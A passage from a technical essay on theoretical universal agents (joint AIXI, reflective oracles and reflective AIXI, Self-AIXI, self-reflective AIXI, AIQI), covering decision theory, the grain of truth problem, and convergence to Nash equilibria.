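| Policy-evidential | Yes | Yes | Yes | $\mu(s \mid h_{<t},\pi_{t:m})$ |

Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as a kind of action-evidential agent, in which the choice of hypothesis $\nu_i$ takes the place of the hidden state. AIXI's entry would be "no" in all three columns, so it is more extreme than the causal agent, which sets aside only the action it is now considering.

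Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people sick and also makes them fond of cats. Suppose half the population has the parasite, and an infected person pets a kitten with probability 0.8, while a healthy person does so with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten has utility 1 and being sick has utility −10. The causal agent expects 1 − 5 = −4 if it pets the kitten and −5 if it doesn't, so it pets the kitten. The evidential agent expects 1 − 8 = −7 if it pets the kitten and −2 if it doesn't, so it gives up a harmless pleasure, even though petting doesn't cause the infection.

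Once the causal agent has petted the kitten, however, the petting is a past action, and the agent raises its probability of having the parasite from 0.5 to 0.8. If a cure costs 6, it would have refused the cure before meeting the kitten but will now buy it. An agent that updated like AIXI would stay at 0.5 and refuse the cure both times.

The sequential causal agent treats each choice as free for only one step, which has an odd result when the sickness is delayed. Suppose the agent feels the pleasure of petting at once and the sickness one step later. When it predicts the sickness, its formula already counts the petting as a past action, and so as evidence of infection. Its estimates become −7 and −2, the same as the evidential agent's, and it leaves the kitten alone.

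The two evidential agents can also disagree. In another version of the problem, a doctor can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee, and the agent may or may not meet a kitten later. The policy-evidential agent knows that it would refuse to pet the kitten, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't draw that conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. Everitt and colleagues describe this as the difference between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". They conclude that neither causal nor evidential theory is the final answer, because evidential agents do worse in the parasite problems and causal agents do worse in Newcomb's problem.

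All these agents need some uncertainty about themselves. Everitt and colleagues require every action to have positive probability in every hidden state, because an agent can't condition on something it considers impossible. Levi's worry therefore has a mathematical counterpart, since an agent certain that it would take A could no longer work out what B would lead to. Joint AIXI never becomes certain of its next action, because the universal prior gives every finite history positive probability.

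An action's probability can still come close enough to zero to cause trouble. Suppose joint AIXI is almost sure that it lives in an ordinary world, where it would take B only once in a trillion times. It gives a one-in-a-million chance to a bizarre world where it would take B half the time. When it considers taking B, the odds become 500,000 to 1 in favour of the bizarre world, so its estimate of B's value comes almost entirely from that world. If B is disastrous there but harmless in reality, the agent will avoid B and never learn that it is harmless. Wyeth raises a similar concern about an agent that reads its own source code, and considers it an open problem what happens when learning drives the probabilities of some actions very close to zero.

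### What joint AIXI can learn

Solomonoff's guarantee that predictions converge to the truth assumes that a computable source generates the whole sequence. Joint AIXI generates the actions in its own history and is outside its own hypothesis class, so the guarantee does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

They rely on the solution to another puzzle from Hutter's 2009 list. The puzzle concerns an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Hutter remarked that any child would soon predict the repeated bits, but he did not know whether Solomonoff's prior would. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that the prior can fail to predict them.

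Their proof constructs a string that leads Solomonoff's prior $M$ to expect the sequence to end:

1. Choose a number $n$ and start with an empty string.
2. Run the approximation of $M$ that rises from below. Whenever it gives one possible continuation a probability above $2^{-n}$, add the opposite bit to the string.
3. Repeat this for as long as possible. Each added bit uses up more than $2^{-n}$ of the available probability, so the string stops growing after fewer than $2^n$ bits.

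At the end, the two possible continuations have a combined probability of at most $2^{1-n}$. The string itself has a probability of at least about $1/n^2$, up to a constant factor, because a short program can produce it from $n$ alone. If $n$ is 20 and we ignore that factor, the chance of any further bit is less than 0.001. The program that built the string is still running but will never print anything more, and it accounts for much of the probability that $M$ gives to the string.

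Lattimore and colleagues join many such strings together and then write each bit twice. Along the resulting sequence, the probability of the correct repeated bit neither converges to 1 nor falls to 0. The probability of the wrong bit does fall to 0, so the predictor still assigns the correct bit a higher probability. It errs by continuing to assign too much probability to the sequence stopping.

Wyeth and Hutter apply this to a simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes confident that the reward copies the action, and the total probability it gives to the true percepts tends to 0. AIXI's total probability for the true percepts never falls below a fixed positive bound, whatever actions the agent takes. If the copying environment takes 10 bits to describe, that bound is 1/1024. One set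 of beliefs dominates another if it always gives at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives, so joint AIXI's beliefs don't dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's beliefs don't dominate joint AIXI's either.

The theorem doesn't establish how joint AIXI will behave, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a harmful sequence. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 forever. The history is then an endless row of ones, which is computable, so Solomonoff's guarantee applies again and joint AIXI would learn to predict its rewards. The harmful sequences can't be computable, and an agent that noticed even part of the pattern would have a reason to avoid their zeros. But nobody has proved that joint AIXI settles on the good action, either here or in reasonable environments generally.

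With Solomonoff's normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class. This holds even if an adversary chooses the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. Lattimore and colleagues prove this using the fact that a program can check each repeated bit. Any hypothesis that gets one wrong can be cut off at its first error, turning it into a program that prints a finite string and halts. Such programs' share of the total weight shrinks to zero along any infinite sequence.

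Normalisation makes the predictions no harder to compute, but it discards the missing probability, which AIXI can interpret as a chance of death. The theorem gives no convergence rate and covers only the actions the agent takes, so it doesn't show that joint AIXI chooses well.

No one has yet proved or disproved a similar result for environments with random outcomes. The proof doesn't carry over directly, because if a slot machine pays out 70% of the time, neither a win nor a loss is an error at which a hypothesis could be cut off. Lattimore and colleagues listed this case first among their open questions in 2011. Wyeth and Hutter still considered it open in 2025, and thought a positive answer unlikely. AIXI has a guarantee for computable random environments, so joint AIXI is worse by this standard. Wyeth and Hutter say that these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to build a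 separate mixture that takes actions as inputs.

They also mention a compromise that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on how well they predict percepts. The resulting beliefs dominate both AIXI's and joint AIXI's, so they lose at most a constant number of bits compared with either. But in the example with two worlds, this mixture assigns both A and B a value of 0.5, because the agent's choice no longer affects the weights. The compromise avoids joint AIXI's failure to learn by giving up the evidence from actions that joint AIXI was meant to use.

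Even if joint AIXI learned perfectly, half of the free-will problem would remain. In the radioactive room, the correct move earns a reward of 1, but radiation replaces half the robot's moves with the wrong one. Work outside earns 0.7. Joint AIXI can learn that it makes the wrong move half the time, but it doesn't use this prediction when it plans a visit. Under its formula, it still plans as if it will make the best move once inside, so it values the visit at 1 and goes in. Wyeth now thinks it more natural for an agent that is uncertain about its future actions to optimise only the next one and predict the rest. Such an agent would value the visit at 0.5 and stay outside.

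## Can an agent consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself?

Joint AIXI loses Solomonoff's guarantee because its actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class. Ordinary AIXI has a similar problem when its environment contains a second AIXI. Game theorists had already encountered this problem when they asked whether rational players can learn to predict one another.

### The grain of truth

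Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who play the same game repeatedly, forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees what the others do, and updates their beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes's rule. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only their own strategy, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by doing so. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium if every player initially gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

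The condition is hard to meet, even though a probability of one in a million is enough, because each player's real strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs. The beliefs therefore have to cover strategies that are best responses to beliefs of the same kind. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

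Some small classes have this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects such an opponent should also use a strategy from the class, cooperating until a defection seems likely enough and then defecting forever.

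This fails once the class includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a player defects because they expect the opponent to defect, but the opponent cooperates. The player now has a reason to go back to cooperating, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will forgive them. But no strategy in the enlarged class defects unprovoked and then goes back to cooperating.

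When two AIXIs share a world, neither has a grain of truth, because each is too hard to compute to be among the other's hypotheses.

More computing power does not help. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If the first shows heads, the second will show tails, but then the first should have shown tails too. Every pair of definite moves leaves one player with a reason to switch, and if each program tries to simulate the other, neither ever finishes.

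Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) add in *Reflective Oracles* that this would not be solved by a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will stop. A program with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary program, but it can't in general predict another program that has one.

### An oracle that is allowed to randomise

A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult the oracle itself. *Embedded Agency* contrasts this with an infinite hierarchy of increasingly powerful oracles, each able to handle only programs at lower levels.

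A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The program may flip coins and may consult the same oracle $O$. The oracle must satisfy two conditions:

$$P(T^O(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers } 1, \qquad P(T^O(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers } 0.$$

If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, this happens only when the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$. For a program that sometimes runs forever, it happens over a range of values of $p$. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2, the oracle must answer 1 when $p$ is below 0.3 and 0 when $p$ is above 0.5, but it may give either answer when $p$ is between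 these values.

The hardest test is a program $M$ that uses the oracle to predict its own output and then outputs the opposite. This is possible because a standard trick lets a program refer to its own code. $M$ queries the oracle on whether $M$ will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns 1 and 1 if it returns 0. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$.

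| Suppose $M$ outputs 1 with probability | The oracle must then answer | So $M$ really outputs 1 with probability | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Less than 1/2 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | Either, at random | $1-r$, which is 1/2 if $r$ = 1/2 | Yes |

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query by flipping a fair coin. The paradox disappears because the answer is no longer a definite prediction of what $M$ will do.

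This shows that one awkward program has a consistent answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use a fixed-point theorem to prove that consistent answers exist for all programs at once. In the example, each value of $r$ determines how often $M$ outputs 1, and that frequency determines which values of $r$ the two conditions allow. A value of $r$ is consistent if it is among the values it leads to. The conditions allow only $r = 1$ when the frequency is above 1/2 and only $r = 0$ when it is below, but at exactly 1/2 they allow everything from 0 to 1. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at 1/2, the allowed value would jump from 0 to 1 and skip the only consistent one.

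Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to rules like this one, which assign each point a set of allowed points. It guarantees that some point is in its own set if the space is compact and convex, every set is non-empty and convex, and the rule has a closed graph (when a sequence of points converges, and a sequence of points allowed for them also converges, the second limit is allowed for the first).

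For a reflective oracle, a single point consists of infinitely many probabilities, one for each query and one for the output of each program. Rules connect these probabilities at each step of a computation. If a program is about to flip a fair coin, its probability of outputting 1 must be the average of the probabilities for the two states it may enter. If it is about to consult the oracle, the average is weighted by the oracle's probabilities of answering 1 and 0. A program that has stopped has probability 1 if it output 1 and probability 0 if it output 0. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem implies that some assignment of probabilities satisfies every rule.

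### Building reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, used the oracle to build a predictor that can be one of its own hypotheses. They first had to deal with programs that run forever, and did so by searching for the value of $p$ at which the oracle's answer changes:

1. Start with $p$ = 1/2 and flip a fair coin.
2. If it lands heads, output the oracle's answer for the current $p$.
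3. If it lands tails, move $p$ up when the answer is 1 and down when it is 0, halving the step each time, and flip again.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The search queries the oracle at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, and gets the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1. It stops at these queries with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so the three answers of 1 contribute 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875 to the probability of outputting 1. Later queries supply the rest of the 0.7. The search stops with probability 1 even if the original program never does, and the oracle assigns any missing probability to 0 or 1.

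The predictor then draws a program at random from a simplicity prior. It computes the probability that this program would have produced the data so far, keeps the program with that probability, and otherwise draws again. The program it keeps supplies the next bit. This procedure gives the same probabilities as Bayes's rule. It is itself a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class. Fallenstein and colleagues consider an environment that always produces the bit to which their predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor learns to give each bit a probability of 1/2.

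Reflective AIXI applies this construction to environments that take actions as inputs. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment that never stops producing percepts, and also environments that use the oracle. Because the oracle redistributes all missing probability, missing probability can no longer represent death, and the agent's designers would have to represent death as a state that the agent can't leave.

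The agent can choose between two actions with a single query. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be their expected values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent asks whether a certain program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, where the program's actual probability of doing so is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\big].$$

If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, this probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may randomise, but either action is then optimal. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had stated that an optimal policy could be computed with the oracle, and Leike and colleagues proved it. They also proved that the agent's mixture over environments is in its own class, so the class includes worlds containing other reflective AIXIs.

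Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, where the first wins if the pennies match and the second wins if they differ. If the second were more likely to show heads, the first would be certain to show heads, and the second would then be certain to show tails, which is a contradiction. The same happens if the second is more likely to show tails. The only consistent solution is for both to be indifferent and for the oracle to make each show heads half the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved more generally that when such agents know the game and play it once, they always play a Nash equilibrium. The oracle's answers supply the randomness that game theory otherwise assumes players have.

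### Finding an oracle in the limit

The original existence proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues describe a program that computes one in the limit. It lists all possible queries, and at stage $k$ it assigns answers to the first $k$, with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and checks whether their behavior so far contradicts the answers. If so, it backtracks and tries other answers. Each stage has finitely many options, and the existence theorem guarantees that some path continues forever. The program therefore revises each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

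This makes reflective AIXI easier to compute than AIXI in one respect. Reflective AIXI has an exactly optimal policy that is limit-computable, whereas *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that only approximately optimal versions of AIXI are. The difference comes partly from how they handle ties. A program that can only estimate two values ever more closely may never determine that they are equal, but the reflective agent uses the oracle to choose in such cases. The resulting optimal policy is generally random, and deterministic optimal policies typically cannot be computed even with the oracle.

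Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, mainly because of this result. Anyone could stop the program early and use its provisional answer, but they wouldn't know how accurate it was.

### Do such agents learn to play well together?

Reflective AIXIs with a grain of truth may still not reach an equilibrium if they also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which neither player knows that it is playing matching pennies, or even that there is another player. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. Each could win every round by changing its play, but each started with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would lead to a reward of 0 forever, so neither tries one and finds out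 that this is false.

Their convergence theorem is therefore about a different agent, which uses Thompson sampling. It draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs instead of averaging over all of them, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. How long it waits between draws depends on how it discounts future reward. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the next 22 steps carry about 90% of the weight the agent gives to all future reward. The stretches between draws must cover a growing share of that weight over time. The random draws make the agent explore things that a Bayesian with an unlucky prior would avoid forever.

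Leike and colleagues proved that if all players in a computable game use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for every ε > 0 the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response tends to 1. The game doesn't have to be a repeated one, and the policies are limit-computable.

The theorem compares each player with the best it can still do, not with what it could have done from the start. In HeavenHell, where one wrong action leads to a reward of 0 forever, a player counts as playing perfectly after making that mistake. Players can therefore converge to an equilibrium after ruining their prospects. They may also respond badly in situations that never arise, since they have no chance to learn about them.

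### What the 2025 paper adds

The 2016 paper claimed without proof that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to Bayesian players in known repeated games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) supplies the proof. It constructs a mixture of strategies that itself belongs to the reflective class. For every strategy in the class, the mixture gives each sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. If each player uses this mixture to predict the others and then plays a best response, play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper had claimed that they did.

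The result is surprising because a Bayesian never needs to randomise, but both players randomise in the only equilibrium of a single round of matching pennies. Wyeth and colleagues show that players who care almost only about the current round end up playing heads and tails about equally often.

Two older results seem to rule this out. Nachbar (1996) identified a conflict between predicting opponents well and responding to them optimally. Wyeth and colleagues explain that Nachbar's impossibility theorem requires a condition called purity. Roughly, for every random strategy in the class, the class must also contain a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random strategy gives at least some minimum probability. The reflective class breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round $t$, does the opposite of what the $t$-th program on a list would do. If the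 40th program is deterministic, then in round 40 it takes an action to which this strategy gives zero probability.

The other result is from *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001), which describes very simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. Suppose we add a tiny random amount to each payoff in matching pennies. The values of heads and tails are then almost never exactly equal, so rational players don't randomise. If they could predict each other, each would exploit the other's definite moves, so two rational players can't both predict well.

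Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle determines how to fill in the missing probability of programs that never stop. These programs are part of each player's beliefs, so the oracle can shift those beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the objection mathematically, but it makes the result less convincing as a model of real players, who have nothing to adjust their beliefs so precisely.

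### How good a repair is it?

Reflective oracles meet one important demand of AIXI's critics by letting an agent consider a world that contains its equals. The agent doesn't have to treat other players differently from the rest of the environment or assume that it is smarter than all of them. The main doubts concern the oracle, because many different oracles satisfy the definition.

In a game where two drivers meet on a road, each receives 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they collide. The game has three Nash equilibria, in which both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. Drivers running the same code will therefore always pass safely with one oracle and collide half the time with another, so the problem of choosing an equilibrium becomes the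 problem of choosing an oracle.

The choice of oracle also affects which worlds the agent can consider. The class includes every computable environment whatever the oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. The output an oracle assigns to a program that never stops can be chosen freely, so these outputs can encode any information.

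The agents must also share one oracle. If one driver's oracle predicts that both will keep left and the other's predicts that both will keep right, each driver makes the best response to a false prediction and they collide. Learning from the collision may not help, because a driver with a different oracle may be outside the first driver's hypothesis class. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is most natural for one agent that predicts both itself and its environment, because that agent only has to agree with itself.

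Sharing an oracle does not make an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues call agents that don't reason this way "decoupled" and propose a different solution, embedded equilibria, for those that do.

Reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computation. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. For example, a chess program that could work out its opponent's move in a million years has to guess it if it has only an hour. Wyeth and Hutter consider the need for unlimited computation a serious limitation, and add that it is unclear how an agent without computational limits would treat the prospect of improving itself.

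The oracle removes only one of the two obstacles that keep AIXI from treating itself as part of the world. Reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, but it still plans with a $\max$ at every future step. In the earlier hammer example, it would still expect to pull the good lever after damaging its own computer. But because an agent's own policy can now be among its hypotheses, the agent can predict its later choices, as Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI do, instead of assuming they will be optimal.

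## Does an agent that predicts its own behaviour still act well?

An agent that predicts its later choices can plan by working out what it would do after each possible next action, then taking the action with the best predicted outcome. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined such an agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). They wanted a theory of game-playing programs such as MuZero, not a way to make AIXI part of its world. These programs search many moves ahead and also train a network to predict the moves that the search selects. AIXI repeats its whole search after every percept, whereas a program that can predict its own decisions reuses earlier work.

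### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments, whose weights change only with percepts. The other, $\zeta$ (zeta), is a mixture over the policies that the agent might be following, and its weights change only with actions:

$$\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}), \qquad \omega(\pi \mid h_{1:t}) = \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t})}.$$

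If one policy gave the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the odds in favour of the first triple. The agent then chooses

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) := \arg\max_{a} Q_\xi^\zeta(h_{<t}, a),$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta$ is the discounted reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and $\zeta$ generates all its later actions. The formula maximises over the next action only.

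This is enough to keep the robot out of the radioactive room. It has made the wrong move there half the time, so $\zeta$ predicts the same for the next visit, and Self-AIXI works outside instead. In the hammer example, $\zeta$ can include policies that pull the bad lever after a blow to the computer. If these policies have more than half the weight when the agent considers the blow, using the hammer is worth less than 2, and the agent pulls the good lever.

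An agent that optimises one action at a time may still become far-sighted. The action it picks is always at least as good, by its own estimate, as what $\zeta$ predicted it would do. This action goes into its record, and $\zeta$ learns to predict such improvements. Meulemans and colleagues explain that once the agent expects to optimise one step at a time, optimising one more step amounts to planning two steps ahead. When it has learned to predict this too, it is in effect planning three steps ahead, and so on.

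### What the optimality proof assumed

Catt and colleagues proved that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's, both measured under the mixture $\xi$, tends to 0 along the histories that Self-AIXI generates. The proof needs two substantial assumptions.

One assumption is that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies that $\zeta$ covers. This is the grain-of-truth problem again, which Catt and colleagues left open. Wyeth and colleagues solved it with a reflective oracle. If both mixtures cover everything computable with the same oracle, a version of Self-AIXI that may break ties at random is in its own policy class.

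The other assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Let $\Delta(h)$ be the difference between the best possible value after history $h$ and the value the agent expects given how it predicts it will behave. From some time on, the condition requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big] \le (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big], \qquad 1+\alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

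The left side is the expected shortfall after the action that makes it largest, and the right side is based on the actions the agent is likely to take. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the left side can exceed the average on the right by at most about 11%, so the agent must expect to behave almost as well after an action it would never take as after its usual ones.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the natural choice for a universal agent. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", and illustrates the problem with an example from a researcher known as Diffractor.

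### Sink or swim

Suppose an agent is on an island and would prefer to be on the next one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Staying put is worth 0.5, swimming across 1 and drowning 0.

AIXI plans to jump in and swim, which is worth 1. A self-predicting agent first has to estimate the probability $p$ that it would swim after jumping. Jumping is worth $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$, so if $p$ is 0.4, the agent stays where it is. Yet if it were in the water, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0.

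Waiting does not correct the mistake, because any hypothesis that predicts that the agent will stay on land keeps its weight, whatever it predicts for the water. The rule "always do nothing" is very short and fits an agent that never jumps, but an agent that followed it in the water would drown. The sensible off-policy condition also fails here. If the choice arises only once, the agent's expected shortfall is 0 after staying and 0.6 after jumping, and multiplying 0 by $1+\alpha$ still gives 0.

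The agent's doubt would be justified if something really could interfere with its swimming. Suppose cramp overrides its movements 60% of the time and it then sinks:

| In the water, the agent would | AIXI jumps and can expect | An agent with $p$ = 0.4 stays and gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always swim | 1 | 0.5 |
| Swim 40% of the time because of cramp | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Wyeth says there seem to be inherent trade-offs here. Designers could make the agent trust itself by having it plan the whole crossing, but then it would ignore the possibility of cramp.

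### One mixture instead of two

Self-AIXI never treats its actions as evidence about the world, because it updates its two mixtures separately. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI has a single universal mixture $\xi$ over whole histories, as joint AIXI does, but builds it with a reflective oracle. It chooses

$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) := \arg\max_{a_t}\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \,\Big|\, h_{<t}a_t\Big].$$

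Unlike joint AIXI, this agent belongs to its own hypothesis class, because the oracle lets it compute its choices. If the environment is also computable with the oracle, the agent's predictions of actions and percepts converge to the truth along the actual history.

Unlike hardened AIXI, the agent can therefore also learn about most kinds of action corruption without recomputing its past choices. Wyeth considers interference that leaves every action with at least a fixed positive probability of being carried out. The agent then keeps seeing the results of every action, and its estimates of their values converge to the true ones. If each choice has a small, uniform chance of turning into another action, the agent eventually makes the best choice given that noise. If its choice has no effect, every choice is equally good.

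The difference between one mixture and two turns out to be small when there is an oracle. Write $\psi$ for Self-AIXI's mixture over environments, to distinguish it from the joint mixture $\xi$, and $\psi^\zeta$ for its combined beliefs about a history. Wyeth's argument has two halves:

1. A program can use the oracle to draw actions from $\zeta$ and percepts from $\psi$. This program is one of the joint hypotheses, so $\xi$ is at least some fixed fraction of $\psi^\zeta$.
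2. The joint mixture's predictions of actions form a policy, and its predictions of percepts form an environment. Both are computable with the oracle, so $\zeta$ and $\psi$ give them positive weight. Multiplying the two weights shows that $\psi^\zeta$ is at least some fixed fraction of $\xi$.

If the weights in the second half are both $2^{-10}$, Self-AIXI's total prediction loss can exceed self-reflective AIXI's by at most 20 bits, no matter how long the history is. An agent that starts with separate mixtures can therefore approximately learn that its actions and its world are connected, and one that starts with a joint mixture can learn that they are not. The argument depends on the oracle, which makes the conditional predictions computable so that they can serve as hypotheses.

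A 20-bit difference can still change individual decisions, since it corresponds to a factor of about a million. It matters most for actions the agent considers very unlikely, because a small absolute difference in belief can completely change what it expects to follow from them.

### The self-trust theorem and its broken proof

If self-reflective AIXI could fail only through lack of confidence in itself, giving it more confidence should be enough. Wyeth's theorem was meant to establish this. Let $\psi$ now be the true environment, which the theorem takes to be deterministic. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is supposed to be a $\delta > 0$ such that if

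$$\xi \ge (1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S},$$

then $\pi_S$ is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in $\psi$. The condition says that the agent gives a weight of at least $1-\delta$ to the truth about itself and its world. The idea is that an agent that always takes the best next action, and rightly expects to keep doing so, is choosing as well as one that plans its whole life.

Wyeth has since added a note to the essay saying the theorem is broken. The gap is in the first lemma, which repeatedly replaces the value of the agent's later behaviour with a maximum over its estimates for each action. This fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it would not take. Wyeth does not think the theorem is true as stated, though a special "cooperative" oracle might repair it.

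The swimmer example shows how the gap arises. Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to the true hypothesis, that it stays on land but would swim if it were in the water, and 1% to the hypothesis that it jumps in and sinks. To value jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped. This rules out the true hypothesis, which gives jumping probability 0, and leaves only the hypothesis that the agent sinks. The agent therefore values jumping at 0 and stays on land, as the true hypothesis predicted, and it would do so even if it were 99.9999% sure of that hypothesis.

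The swimmer example also shows why a seemingly minor inconsistency in the definition of Self-AIXI matters. One of Catt and colleagues' formulas keeps the policy weights fixed while the agent considers an action, but the rest of their paper implies that the weights should change. Wyeth and colleagues say that the formula is probably unintended, and that it would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. Under this formula, the swimmer would still be 99% sure that it would swim when it considered the jump, so it would value the jump at 0.99 and go in. Evidential reasoning about its own actions can therefore make an agent lose trust in itself in a way that causal reasoning does not.

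### Predicting returns directly

Kim and Lee take self-prediction a step further with AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. AIQI has no model of its environment and no explicit model of its policy. It predicts only the return of each action, which is a discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. For practical reasons it counts the next $H$ rewards and rounds down to a multiple of $1/M$:

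$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\big(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1}\big), \qquad z_t = \tfrac{1}{M}\lfloor M R_t \rfloor.$$

With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625. If $M$ is 10, this becomes 0.6.

AIQI predicts $z_t$ with a Bayesian mixture over rules for predicting returns. The return of an action isn't known until $H$ steps have passed, so the agent can't insert the latest returns into its history. Kim and Lee instead insert one return every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. If $H$ is 3 and $N$ is 4, then at step 21 the agent uses the returns from steps 17, 13, 9 and so on, all of which it can already calculate. At step 22 it uses those from steps 18, 14, 10 and so on. This takes four separate mixtures, which the agent uses in rotation.

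With probability $1-\tau$, AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, and otherwise it picks an action at random. The returns depend on its own future behaviour, so it implicitly predicts itself. Its mixtures must therefore give positive weight to the rule that correctly predicts its returns, and this rule depends on the mixtures. Reflective oracles again provide a class that meets this condition if the environment is computable with the oracle.

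Kim and Lee prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, AIQI can be configured so that its value eventually stays, with probability 1, within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable in every environment for which the grain of truth holds. Catt and colleagues tried to prove less for Self-AIXI, since they compared it with AIXI, which may itself do badly in the true environment. AIXI can't have AIQI's guarantee for small $\varepsilon$, because it never randomises. Kim and Lee also show that AIQI comes within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under AIXI's mixture, and that several AIQI agents in one world converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if each has a grain of truth.

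### Why a little randomness is enough

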